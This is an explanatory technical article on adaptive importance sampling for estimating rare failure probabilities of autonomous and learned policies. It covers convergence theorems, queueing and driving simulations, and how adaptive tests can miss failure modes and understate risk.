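F(J) is the list of targets, one for each state. The proof shows that F is a *contraction*, which means that applying it to two different sets of guesses brings them closer together. In the simplest case, every state has at least a 10% chance of ending the run at the next step. Averaging over the next state then leaves at most 90% of the largest difference between the two sets, because both give end states a value of zero. If some states cannot end the run directly, the proof uses a distance that weights each state differently,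 and the factor is again below 1. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, which here is the set of true values J\*.

Each test step updates only the state that the run has just left. In the differential equation, this adds a factor π_s(t), the share of steps that start from state s:

dJ(s)/dt = π_s(t) × [F_s(J) − J(s)]

The sampling probabilities affect how often the runs visit each state, and therefore how fast the estimate for that state changes, but not the value it converges to. The proof needs each state's share of the visits to stay above some positive minimum. The restart distribution and the floor on the sampling probabilities ensure this, and the floor also bounds the noise, as the general convergence conditions require.

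### The two theorems

Theorem 1 covers decreasing steps that meet the two classical step-size conditions. With probability 1, the guesses converge to the true values J\*, and the sampling probabilities converge to

max(Q\*(s→s′), δ) / Σ max(Q\*(s→s″), δ)

where the sum runs over all moves out of s. The floor thus keeps the sampling slightly away from the ideal without biasing the values. In the example, the sampled chance of a crash settles at about 99.9% instead of 100%, but the guess still converges to 0.02.

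Theorem 2 covers a constant step a. If a is small enough and δ is of about the same order, the long-run mean squared errors of the guesses and of the sampling probabilities are both of order a. This bound is very weak for rare failures, because an error bound proportional to 0.01 doesn't usefully constrain an estimate of a probability of 10⁻²⁵. Ahamed and colleagues also accept that the theorem has little value for the large steps they prefer.

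The method does much better than the bound because its noise shrinks as it learns. With the ideal sampling probabilities and the true values, [c + J\*(s′)] × P(s→s′)/Q\*(s→s′) equals J\*(s) for every move the tester can draw, so even a large constant step size adds no error. In practice the floor leaves a little noise.

### Tests on queues

Ahamed and colleagues tested the method on simulated queues. In the smallest, customers pass through two servers in turn, and each server is busy about 8% of the time. The rare event is the number of customers reaching a limit N before the system empties again. For N = 25, the exact probability is 2.87 × 10⁻²⁵. All the guesses started at 0.1, which for the starting state is more than 10²³ times too high. Each run had 300,000 steps, and the researchers averaged 200 runs for each step size.

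| Step size | Average estimate (× 10⁻²⁵) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.15 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 2.87 | 0.00002 |
| 0.5 | 2.87 | 0.00002 |
| 0.9 | 2.87 | 0.017 |
| 0.98 | 2.69 | 1.4 |
| 0.98, decreasing after 100,000 steps | 2.13 | 0.11 |

Steps between 0.2 and 0.9 all give the right answer. With a step of 0.1, the estimate is 45% too high because the starting guess still affects it. With a step of 0.98, in the last row, the estimate is 26% too low. Each result almost completely replaces the previous guess. The moves that the tester draws most often have small weights, so the guess is usually too low, and an occasional rare move with a large weight makes it jump. Shrinking the steps then preserves much of the error. In both cases, the true value lies far outside the margin of error, so close agreement between runs does not prove that the method has converged.

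The researchers also compared their method with two others that use complete runs. One is a batch method that simulates many runs from every state with fixed sampling probabilities, estimates all the values, and then recalculates the probabilities. The other is a cross-entropy method with separate probabilities for each state. For N = 12, where the true probability is 1.47 × 10⁻¹¹, all three started from the nominal probabilities. The step-by-step method took half a second, while neither of the others converged in two hours.

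The batch method got stuck in its second round. It had learned never to let the system empty, so a run could end only by reaching the limit. Because the probabilities were fixed for the whole round, the first run continued for 8.9 billion steps without reaching it. The step-by-step method also soon learns to avoid the empty state, but it keeps adjusting the probabilities during the run.

The other methods did better when the researchers started them with sampling probabilities that made the queues grow. The batch method then solved N = 12 in 99,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the step-by-step method. At N = 150, where the probability is 2.19 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹, the batch method needed 3.1 billion steps and the step-by-step method needed 600 million. At N = 50, the cross-entropy method estimated the probability as 3.11 × 10⁻⁵², about half the true value of 6.03 × 10⁻⁵², though its margin of error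 was again tiny. The comparison covered only the basic versions of both methods. An improved cross-entropy method can handle queueing networks with over a million states by grouping similar states together.

In a network of five queues with 42,505 states, the step-by-step method estimated a probability of 7.79 × 10⁻¹⁶ in under two hours. With a higher limit, the same network has about 3.2 million states, too many for the researchers to store a value for each.

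### When the ideal proposal avoids failure

The same updates can estimate the average time until a failure. The tester replaces c with the time the system spends in each state, and J(s) becomes the expected time until failure. But the ideal probabilities now favour moves to the states furthest from failure, where J(s) is large.

Ahamed and colleagues measured this effect in the five-queue network with N = 5. Starting from an empty system, a nominal run took about 2,400 steps to reach the limit. A run took 28 steps with the probabilities learned for estimating the failure chance and 13.6 million with those learned for estimating the mean time.

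*Importance sampling of unbounded random stopping times* (2026) describes an extreme version of the problem. For the time until a continuously moving system leaves a region, simply minimising the average squared result leads to estimators that formally have zero variance but never finish running.

For the queues, a ratio solves the problem. Call the time from an empty system until it either reaches the limit or empties again a cycle. Then:

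mean time to failure = average length of a cycle / chance that a cycle reaches the limit

Random testing can estimate the numerator, and the step-by-step method can estimate the denominator. For N = 5, this gave 0.5617/0.00567, or about 99.1, in half a minute. The direct method took nine minutes to give the same answer.

### One-step weights and whole-path weights

Most importance sampling multiplies the ratios P/Q from all the steps of a run into a single weight, as in the runway example. Suppose the ratio at each step has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3, independently of the other steps. Over 100 steps, the average square of the weight is then 1.09¹⁰⁰, or about 5,500, so its standard deviation is about 74. The step-by-step method never multiplies ratios, so each update contains noise from only one ratio.

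However, every update relies on the guess for the next state, which introduces a bias that whole-path weights don't have. Suppose a calm state leads to the risky state from the example with probability 0.01 and otherwise to a safe ending. The calm state's true value is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. But while the guess for the risky state is still 0.19, the updates for the calm state move its estimate towards 0.0019, nearly ten times the true value.

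The one-step method also needs a complete description of the state. If the policy remembers earlier events and the state leaves out that memory, the same state can have different failure chances depending on what happened before. The updates then estimate an average that depends on how the tester samples, and the sampling probabilities no longer cancel. Whole-path weights are still correct as long as the tester knows the nominal and the sampled probability of every random choice.

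The two kinds of weight can be combined. According to Ahamed and colleagues, Kuruganti and Strickland had earlier proposed computing rough values first, fixing the sampling probabilities that follow from them, and then estimating p from complete weighted runs. The first stage then only has to find good sampling probabilities.

Methods that use complete runs also have convergence theorems. *Exponential convergence of adaptive importance sampling estimators for Markov chain expectations* (Meester, 2018) proves that they converge at an exponential rate for most problems whose zero-variance distribution is a Markov chain. However, this rate is per round of testing, and the batch method in the queueing test never completed its second round.

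### From a chain to a policy in an environment

The 2006 method assumes that the tester knows every transition probability and can change it, which is rarely true for a policy in a complicated simulator. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008), the tester changes only the probability of a rare event that doesn't depend on the policy's actions, such as a broken cable. The tester doesn't need to know how the system behaves with or without the event.

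Their method splits the value of each state into a part from the rare event and a part from normal operation, then samples the event in proportion to its part. They prove that the estimated values converge, and that the sampling rate converges to the best rate if that rate lies between δ and 1 − δ. On small random chains, the method did almost as well as the 2006 version, although it controlled much less.

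Frank and colleagues also evaluated a policy that builds and maintains a telephone and data network between ten cities, where each link fails about once in four years. The method learned to make each link fail about once every 54 days. Its estimate of the policy's long-run profit settled quickly, while the estimate from unmodified simulations varied widely and converged slowly.

*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduced *Accelerated Policy Evaluation*, which gives the tester control over more of the environment. As in adaptive stress testing, an adversary chooses a disturbance at each step, such as the acceleration of another car or an error in the controls. The tester knows the nominal probability of each disturbance but doesn't need a formula for how the simulator responds. The one-step weight is the nominal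 probability of the disturbance divided by the adversary's probability of drawing it. The two updates are otherwise the same as before.

Following the proof of Theorem 1, Xu and colleagues state a theorem that the adversary converges to the zero-variance distribution when there are finitely many states and actions. The stated limit cannot be exactly right, because their update has the same floor δ, and the zero-variance distribution gives zero probability to any disturbance that leads straight to a safe ending. The limit must be the clipped version from the 2006 theorem.

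Some noise also remains if the policy acts at random, because the adversary controls only the environment. A tester who can control the policy's random choices could reweight those too. *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025) describes research on this problem, including a method by Liu and Zhang that chooses the sampling probabilities for the current step that would be best if all later steps followed the original policy.

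### How Accelerated Policy Evaluation performed

The first test used a small grid in which a trained agent had to reach a goal square while the adversary controlled a block of lava. The agent failed in about 4 runs out of 1,000. Xu and colleagues stopped each method once its estimate of the failure rate had varied by less than 1% over 2,000 steps. The adaptive method took 552 runs on average and random testing took 19,306, and both gave estimates close to the true rate. Random testing needed 35 times as many runs but only 9 times as many simulator steps, because the adaptive runs lasted about four times as long.

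Continuous positions and speeds do not fit in a table, so the researchers built a second version that replaces the table of values with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the value of a state from those of similar states. A neural network generates the disturbances. This version changes the adversary only after runs that end in failure, and spreads the credit for the failure over the whole run. The theorem does not cover these changes.

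The team tried this version in three tests. In two, a car turned left at constant speed across the path of another car, which the adversary controlled. The third used a simulated lunar lander with disturbed controls. For comparison, they divided the continuous quantities into small intervals and ran the original table method and a cross-entropy method on them. The table gives the average estimate over five random seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

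| Method | Intersection 1 (failures per 100) | Intersection 2 (failures per million) | Lunar lander (failures per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 6.34 | 1.70 | 1.30 |
| Version for continuous states | 6.27 (6.27) | 2.78 (2.88) | 1.28 (1.28) |
| Original method on intervals | 5.59 (0.47) | 2,449 (149) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| Cross-entropy on intervals | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.13 (0.07) |
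| Random testing | 6.57 (6.57) | 0.00 (0.00) | 1.38 (0.42) |

In the second intersection, the new version converged within 3,000 steps, or about 1,000 runs. By then three quarters of its runs ended in a crash, compared with fewer than two in a million under the nominal distribution. The researchers had started it with disturbances that varied more than the nominal ones, so that some crashes would occur early on.

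They compare the 1,000 runs with the 1,762,193 that they say random testing would need. That figure is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), the number of random runs that gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. Estimating p with a 10% error would take about 59 million random runs. The adaptive estimates were much less precise than that, with a standard deviation 1.7 times the true rate. Random testing would reach the same relative error after about 200,000 runs, so the saving at equal precision was about 200-fold, which is still large.

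The other two tests don't show a clear gain. The new version's standard deviations were about as large as the true rates. Xu and colleagues write that their method had a lower variance than random testing in the lander test, but they report a standard deviation of 1.28 per thousand for their method and 0.42 per thousand for random testing. They also emphasise that their method had the smallest bias in all three tests. With only five seeds and such high variation, most of the differences in bias between their method and random testing could easily be due to chance.

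The original method, applied to intervals, is the closest to the theorem's method, but it overestimated the risk about 1,400-fold in the second intersection and found almost no risk in the lander test. Dividing a continuous space into intervals puts situations with different failure chances into the same state, so the proof no longer applies. The researchers also attribute the errors to the loss of structure.

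The cross-entropy method produced more crashes than the new version at both intersections, but its estimates of the crash probability were close to zero. Xu and colleagues suspect that it concentrated on some of the failure modes and missed the rest, which makes a weighted estimate too low. Judging the methods by the number of crashes they found would therefore have favoured the one with the lowest estimated crash probability.

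### Proposals that depend on the current state

Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, kept whole-path weights but trained neural networks that take the current state of the run and output a proposal distribution for the next disturbance. If the disturbances are the only source of chance in a run, the ideal distribution is the same as Q\* in the 2006 method.

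The test system was a controller that balances a pendulum against random pushes. The pendulum can fall left or right. With continuous pushes, a single network usually learned only one of these failures, and its estimates were about 51% too low on average. With two networks, each learned a different direction, and the average error fell to 10%. Early trials with many disturbances per step were unsuccessful.

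Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, train a similar network in a different way. The program stores a set of runs and repeats three steps:

1. It simulates new runs, drawing each disturbance from the network's distribution for the current state.
2. It compares each new run with a stored one and replaces the stored run with probability min(1, new score/old score). The score is the run's importance weight multiplied by a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1 around the failure threshold.
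3. It adjusts the network to make the stored runs more likely.

The stored runs gradually come to resemble samples from the failure-conditional distribution, which reduces the noise in training. The smooth function lets near misses guide the search. The final estimate uses the importance weights of all the runs and counts only real failures.

The team tested the method on the pendulum, a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and a system that stops F-16 fighters from hitting the ground. Each method had 50,000 runs per trial. The last four columns give the average size of the error over ten trials.

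| System | Steps per run | Failures per 100,000 runs | Random testing | Cross-entropy | 2022 method | 2024 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 1.96 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 100 | 5.90 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Collision avoidance | 40 | 2.23 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 | 200 | 6.59 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The reference values come from 10 million random runs, which contain only about 200 to 660 failures, so they are uncertain by 4% to 7%. This makes the smallest errors hard to distinguish from errors in the reference values. The advantage over the other methods is much larger than this uncertainty.

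The cross-entropy method in this comparison used the same distribution of disturbances in every state. For the pendulum, it pushed in only one direction and missed about half the failure probability. A state-dependent proposal can push left when the pendulum leans left and right when it leans right, so a single network covers both failure modes.

The F-16 result also shows that whole-path weights can work over long runs. The average error was 9%, even though each run has 200 steps with six disturbances per step. The product of 200 ratios varies greatly between runs under a poor proposal, but it equals p for every run under the ideal one. But Delecki and colleagues do not prove that their training converges to a good proposal.

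## When the policy changes while the tests adapt

All the results so far assume a fixed policy, but developers often train a policy on the failures that the tests find and then test it again. *Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, fine-tunes the driving policy on the borderline cases from its tests.

This problem is circular because the best proposal depends on where the policy fails, which in turn depends on the scenarios it trained on. Aolaritei and colleagues describe the same difficulty in optimisation. Working out the right proposal requires a good decision, but without a good proposal, the rare events that matter turn up too seldom to find a good decision.

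### Two coupled updates

Let θ now stand for the settings of the policy and m for the settings of the proposal. Each round updates both:

θ_{n+1} = θ_n + a_n[h(θ_n, m_n) + noise]

m_{n+1} = m_n + b_n[g(θ_n, m_n) + noise]

Each drift can depend on both θ and m, and this can prevent convergence even without noise. Take a simple policy that drives only in rain and glare, half the time in each. Its one setting is the camera exposure θ, between 0 and 1. A brighter image helps in rain and hurts in glare, so the chance of failure is 0.2(1 − θ) in rain and 0.2θ in glare. Training adjusts θ to reduce failures on the current tests, while multiplicative reweighting moves the tests towards the weather with more failures. If q is the share of tests in rain, the differential equations are

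dθ/dt = 0.2(2q − 1)

dq/dt = 0.2q(1 − q)(1 − 2θ)

The policy and the tests balance at θ = 0.5 and q = 0.5, but they circle this point forever. Suppose the exposure θ starts at 0.5 with 60% of the tests in rain. Training raises θ to 0.70, which makes glare the more dangerous weather. The tests then move to glare, training lowers θ to 0.30, and the cycle repeats. The chance of failure in rain swings between 6% and 14%, but the failure probability in ordinary use is 10% at every exposure, so the training does not reduce it.

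### Separate speeds

One remedy is to hold the policy fixed until the proposal settles, update the policy once, and repeat. *Convergence rate of linear two-time-scale stochastic approximation* calls this kind of approach sound but notes that the wait between updates has to keep growing.

Two different step sizes have a similar effect without the waiting. If a_n/b_n shrinks to zero, the policy barely moves while the proposal settles. With b_n = n^(−0.6) and a_n = 1/n, for example, the proposal's step is 40 times the policy's after 10,000 rounds and 250 times after a million. Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, describes the slow variable as "quasi-static" and the fast one as "quasi-equilibrated". The proposal stays close to λ(θ), its rest point for the current policy, and the policy follows the single equation

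dθ/dt = h(θ, λ(θ))

This works only if λ(θ) changes smoothly with θ. In the exposure example it doesn't, because plain reweighting eventually sends every test to glare if θ is above 0.5 and to rain if θ is below 0.5. Adding a relative-entropy penalty with τ = 0.1 makes the change smooth. At θ = 0.3, for example, the proposal settles at 69% rain. The balance point becomes stable even when the proposal and the policy move at the same speed, with each loop about a fifth the size of the last. If the proposal moves at least 16 times as fast as the policy, the exposure approaches 0.5 without circling.

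Running the two updates at different speeds may slow convergence. Doan (2020) proved in *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* that the mean squared error after k updates shrinks like k^(−2/3), so reducing it 100-fold takes 1,000 times as many updates. *O(1/k) Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2025) improves the rate to 1/k when the updates are contractions, so the same reduction takes 100 times as many updates.

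Neural networks usually violate a more basic condition, that each equation has a single rest point that attracts every solution. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes this condition to prove that both variables converge to one particular limit. Borkar points out that it can fail when one of the updates is gradient descent on a non-convex function, which may have many local minima. The convergence guarantee is then weaker. For example, *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), which updates two competing neural networks at separate speeds, proves convergence only to a local equilibrium.

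### One speed for both

Aolaritei and colleagues update both variables at the same speed. Their "policy" is a decision, such as how to divide an investment, that should minimise an average cost under linear constraints. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a scenario from the current proposal, find the slope of its cost with respect to θ, and multiply it by the importance weight.
2. Draw another scenario from the nominal distribution and use it to estimate how the variance of the weighted slope changes with m.
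3. Multiply both results by the step size and add them to two running totals, G and H.
4. Choose the permitted θ and m that minimise G·θ + H·m + ½|θ − θ_0|² + ½|m − m_0|², where θ_0 and m_0 are the starting values.

Without constraints, step 4 is ordinary gradient descent. With constraints, after finitely many rounds it identifies which of them limit the solution. This helps the proposal settle, because the best proposal can change abruptly when a different constraint takes effect. The final answer is the average of all the values of θ.

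One speed is enough here because the importance weight in step 1 cancels the proposal out of the drift of θ, as in the earlier updates. The decision therefore converges however the proposal changes. The decision still affects the proposal, but the proposal affects only the noise in the decision, so the two can't cycle. In the exposure example, weighted training would have no drift, because the failure probability is the same at every exposure.

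The convergence theorem assumes that θ and m stay within bounds and that the cost is convex in θ, with a single minimum where it curves upwards in every direction. The logarithm of the importance weight must also be convex in m, as it is for shifted normal distributions and mixtures of fixed proposals. Under these and some technical conditions, θ and m converge with probability 1 to the best decision and the best proposal in the chosen family. In the long run, the variance of the averaged decision is as small as if the user had known that proposal from the start.

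The numerical test estimated the value that a standard normal variable exceeds once in 10,000 draws, about 3.72. The search started at 7, and the proposal was a normal distribution whose mean started at 0.2 and could not exceed 1.7. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates clustered around 3.72 after about 40,000 rounds, while those from two methods without importance sampling were still widely scattered after 100,000. Even with the first 40,000 rounds left out, the variance of those two methods was still roughly 1,000 times larger than with importance sampling after 200,000 rounds. In theory, a proposal centred on 1.7 reduces the long-run variance only about 140-fold, so much of the gap is probably due to the other methods' slow convergence.

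Users still have to tune the two step sizes. In this test, both shrink like n^(−0.55), but one starts at 0.05 and the other at 0.000003. The test also breaks one of the technical conditions, which requires that an error in θ disturb the proposal's drift only in proportion to the square of the error. Here the disturbance is proportional to the error. The method still converged, as one would expect when the decision doesn't depend on the proposal.

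The theorem does not cover neural policies because their training is not convex. Many different parameter settings of a network produce the same behaviour, so there is no single minimum. Training can also end in policies that fail in different ways, each with its own best proposal. Importance weights still make the policy's drift independent of the proposal, but nothing guarantees that the policy reaches the best solution.

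### An adversary for language-model training

Some developers leave out the importance weights on purpose, because they want the policy to do well in its worst class and not just on average. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* applies this idea to language models that learn to solve mathematics problems. The method, Prompt-GDRO, repeats three steps during training:

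1. Sort the prompts into groups by how often the model has recently found at least one right answer in eight tries.
2. Update a running average of the training loss in each group: new S_b = (1 − β) × old S_b + β × current loss.
3. Multiply each prompt's effect on the model by exp(ηS_b), up to a cap.

As the model improves during training, prompts move between groups. A prompt changes group only when its success rate crosses the boundary by a set margin, so that noise doesn't move it back and forth.

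The running average also keeps the weights from collapsing onto one group. Apart from the limits on extreme values, steps 2 and 3 are the penalised reweighting rule from earlier, with τ = 1/η and a uniform distribution in place of the nominal one. In a small study on the MATH benchmark, the success rate in the worst group was 33.9% with standard training, 37.7% with the adversary but no running average, and 39.6% with both. The running average kept the adversary's weight spread over about 24 groups, compared with about 12 without it.

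The main experiments trained three sizes of Qwen3 on about 14,000 prompts. The table shows how often at least one of eight answers from each run's best checkpoint was right on a set of benchmarks.

| Model size (parameters) | Standard training | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

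Rollout-GDRO changes how many answers the model writes for each prompt during training, keeping the average at four, and leaves the prompt weights unchanged. It did about as well as Prompt-GDRO, so putting extra weight on hard prompts is not the only way to get this improvement.

The final weights don't reliably show where the model is weak, because the loss in step 2 is a training signal that compares answers to the same prompt with one another. If all the answers are wrong, the reward part of this signal is zero, just as when they are all right.

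The theory behind the method also guarantees little about the final model. It shows that in a convex problem, the *average* policy and average weights over all of training approach an equilibrium, provided that both sides learn well enough. The exposure example behaves this way, averaging exactly 0.5 over each loop without ever settling there. But averaging a neural network's parameters from different stages of training may not produce a network that works.

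### Adding scenarios for robust decisions

*Adaptive Scenario Generation for KL-DRO Around a Learned Density Model* (Brenner and Amin, 2026) uses adaptive scenarios to plan for rare and expensive events, such as high electricity demand on a day with little wind. The plan has to do well under every distribution within a set Kullback–Leibler divergence of the nominal one, which comes from a generative model trained on past records. Each scenario makes the planning problem larger, so the planner can use only a few.

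The program alternates between finding the best plan for its current scenarios and adding new scenarios that are costly under that plan. The target distribution for the new scenarios is proportional to the nominal probability times exp(cost/λ), so a smaller λ favours high costs more strongly. In one version, a defensive mixture keeps the weights bounded. The program can reuse old scenarios because their weights depend only on how it drew them, but it recalculates their costs for each new plan.

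The planning problem needs weights that add up to one, so the program divides each weight by the total. Brenner and Amin say that this biases the objective. Part of this bias is the ratio bias that also affects the cross-entropy method, and the logarithm and the minimisations in the objective add more.

The error can be very large if the proposal leaves out safe scenarios. Suppose the tester of the invented driver draws only rain and glare. The ordinary weighted estimate is correct, but the weights average 0.011 instead of 1. Dividing by their total therefore gives 0.0015/0.011, or 13.6%, which is 91 times the true failure probability. Running more tests doesn't reduce this error. If the proposal also covers normal driving, the error disappears as the number of tests grows.

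In one experiment, a retailer ordered five products using 16 past periods of demand. When demand for every product then shifted, orders based on the record alone cost 643% more than the best possible orders. With 356 cost evaluations, choosing orders using random draws from a generative model reduced the excess cost to 229%, and using draws from a proposal distribution fitted to the costly scenarios reduced it to 52%. Both methods ran for only one round, so the result supports aiming at costly scenarios but doesn't test alternating between adapting the scenarios and updating the orders.

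Brenner and Amin tested adaptive scenario selection on the Texas power grid, using at most 48 scenarios. Even when the scenarios were limited to past days and the method made no allowance for errors in the nominal distribution, choosing days adaptively gave far cheaper plans than using a fixed set. They do not prove that the plans converge.

### When the scenario generator and the driving policy both learn

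Autonomous driving researchers often train a scenario generator against a policy that is learning at the same time. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this can go wrong. The generator may settle on a narrow family of easy crashes and miss other failure modes. The results may also reveal little, because a weak generator causes almost no failures and a weak policy fails almost everywhere. And because the generator and policy both keep changing, the distribution of test scenarios never stabilises.

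One response is to choose scenarios by how likely the current policy is to succeed in them. In *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), this gave better driving policies than fixed sampling or sampling based on past results. The training also used a generator designed to produce difficult situations that a car can still escape.

A policy can also adapt to the patterns of a single generator. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a generator that targets the latest policy in each new round of scenarios. The paper compares SAGE with an older generator, CAT, and a rule-based one. The table shows how often the trained policies crashed in scenarios from each generator.

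| Policy trained on | SAGE scenarios | CAT scenarios | Rule-based scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 31% | 31% | 33% |
| CAT | 37% | 30% | 39% |
| Rule-based | 33% | 35% | 29% |
| Recorded traffic only | 44% | 45% | 46% |

In every column, the policy trained on that generator has the fewest crashes. Some of the gaps are smaller than the reported uncertainty, but a comparison on a single generator would clearly favour the policy trained on it. Crash rates also don't show how a policy avoids crashing. In the SAGE scenarios, the policy trained on rule-based traffic drove a third more slowly than the SAGE policy and completed 50% of the route, compared with 69%.

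Too much training on dangerous scenarios can make a policy worse at ordinary ones. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small classification task. One network trained on many kinds of critical cases and few kinds of ordinary ones, and another did the reverse. On critical cases that the second network had not seen, the first scored 77.2% and the second 45.4%. On ordinary cases, the first scored 70.8% and the second 92.4%. Nie and colleagues try to prevent such losses by making the adversarial scenarios more frequent and more aggressive only gradually.

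He and colleagues instead keep two robot policies. A model trained on the latest policy's failures predicts which scenarios are risky, and a specialist policy trains mainly on those. When the robot is operating, the risk model switches control to the specialist if the situation looks dangerous. Otherwise, the original policy stays in control. Failures fell by 59–67% in walking and object-handling tasks and by 8–25% on benchmarks for robots that follow spoken or written instructions.

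Training also needs different tests than measurement does. He et al. give the best proposal for estimating the training gradient as P(x) times the size of the gradient in scenario x. If the policy always fails in a scenario and no adjustment would help, that scenario contributes nothing to the gradient but may contribute a lot to p.

### Results from training describe many policies

Even with correct weights, each test result applies only to the version of the policy that produced it. Pooling the results from a whole training run estimates the average failure probability across versions, with each version counted in proportion to how often the tester ran it.

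Suppose the invented driver goes through ten rounds of training with the same number of tests in each. For the first four rounds, p is 0.0015. Training then removes the failures in glare, which lowers p to 0.0010 for the next three rounds, and later halves the failures in rain, which lowers p to 0.0005 for the last three. The pooled estimate is 0.00105, about twice the failure probability of the final policy.

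The pooled estimate can also be too low. Suppose the last update also makes the policy fail on one normal drive in a thousand, which raises its true failure probability to about 0.0015. If the proposal covers only rain and glare, the tester never sees the new failures and the pooled estimate stays at 0.00105.

To estimate p for the final policy, the tester has to stop training, run new tests on that exact version, and include some normal driving. If the developers deploy an average of earlier versions, they have to test that average, because none of the training runs used it. Earlier results can still help choose the proposal, as the weaker robots did for Uesato and colleagues. The tester can also rerun old scenarios on the final policy, but scenarios the developers used for repairs will tend to make it look safer than it is.

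## Missed failure modes and estimates that are too low

If the policy is fixed and the weights are correct, the estimate of p is right on average over many repetitions of the whole set of tests, but a tester usually runs the set only once. When the proposal almost never samples a failure mode, nearly every estimate can be too low, with a few high enough to bring the average up to p.

### An unbiased estimate that is usually wrong

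Suppose adaptation leaves the invented driver's proposal with 99.99% of the tests in rain and 0.01% in glare. With the constant 10% steps from the earlier example, the glare share falls from 0.1% to 0.01% in 22 rounds if none of those rounds tests glare. The tester then stops adapting and runs 1,000 tests. A rain failure has weight 0.01, and a glare failure has weight 0.001/0.0001 = 10.

About 100 tests end in a rain failure, and together they contribute 0.0010 to the estimate. The expected number of glare failures is 1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.05, so about 95% of campaigns contain none. These campaigns give estimates close to 0.0010, with an apparent standard error of 0.0001, although the true value is 0.0015. In the other 5%, each glare failure adds 10/1,000 = 0.01, so one such failure raises the estimate to about 0.011. Twenty campaigns would typically give nineteen estimates near 0.0010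 and one near 0.011, which average 0.0015.

The true standard error is 0.0022, more than 20 times the estimate the tester usually sees. A standard 95% confidence interval contains the true value in only about 5% of campaigns. Most of these are campaigns with a glare failure, where the interval runs from below zero to 0.03.

Random testing often misses glare too, with no glare failures in 61% of campaigns of 1,000 tests. But such a campaign has only one or two failures of any kind, so its result is obviously imprecise.

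If adaptation removes glare from the proposal, the estimate is biased and converges to 0.0010. More tests do not reduce this bias, as Wang, Katsevich and Tong point out in *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026). After 1,000 tests, a tester would see little difference between a glare share of 0.0001 and zero.

Their own method shows how easily a good proposal can have this fault. It finds the most likely failure and fits a parabola to the boundary between safe and failing scenarios near that point. A proposal that draws only from beyond the parabola is close to the zero-variance distribution, but it never tests failures on the near side. Wang and colleagues therefore also draw a fixed share of scenarios from the near side. If the near side contains no failures and the rest of the proposal is ideal, a 10% share causes a relative error of only 3.3% after 100 tests.

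Tests can also miss the most likely part of a single failure mode. Suppose the tester centres the proposal on 8 for the landing policy that fails at gusts of 4 or more. More than 99.99% of the tests then end in failure, but 82% of campaigns with 1,000 tests contain no gust between 4 and 4.5, the range that accounts for 89% of the failure probability.

Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, show that with too few tests, a poorly chosen proposal either produces no failures or in effect estimates the probability of a smaller event, which for the lopsided proposal is a failure in rain. In their simulations, proposals shifted too little produced no failures at first, which a tester would notice, while those shifted too far produced failures early but gave estimates that were too low until the sample was large enough. The cross-entropy baseline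 that caused many simulated crashes but estimated a risk of nearly zero probably had the same problem.

### How many tests are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a simple rule. Under conditions that are common in large systems, an accurate estimate of p takes about e^D tests, where D is the relative entropy from the failure-conditional distribution to the proposal:

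D = average of ln(w/p) over the failures in ordinary use

Here w is a failure's importance weight. Weather alone doesn't determine whether the driver fails, so the comparison is between failing runs in ordinary use and all runs under the proposal. The table compares the rule with the number of tests that the variance requires.

| Proposal | e^D | Largest w/p among failures | Tests for a 10% error |
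|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds rain, one third glare | 5.8 | 10 | 630 |
| Random testing | 667 | 667 | 66,600 |
| 99.99% rain, 0.01% glare | 67 | 6,667 | 223,000 |

The lopsided proposal is more than three times worse than random testing, but the rule rates it ten times better because D averages logarithms. Glare accounts for a third of the failures, so making the glare share 1,000 times smaller raises e^D only tenfold, while the wait for a glare failure becomes 1,000 times longer.

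The full theorem allows for this. If n = e^(D+t), the average relative error is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2√(share of ordinary failures with ln(w/p) > D + t/2)

For the lopsided proposal, glare failures exceed this limit until n reaches about 667,000. Until then, the second term alone is 2√(1/3), or 1.15, so the bound guarantees nothing. At 667,000 tests, the second term becomes zero and the bound is 10%. The short rule is reliable only when ln(w/p) is nearly the same for most failures.

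Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found the exact condition. For one fixed policy, the estimate converges eventually if the proposal covers every failure. The harder question is how fast the number of tests must grow as failures become rarer. Beh and colleagues call an estimator consistent if the ratio of the estimate to p tends to 1 along such a sequence of problems. They prove that this happens if and only if

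w(Y)/(np) → 0 in probability

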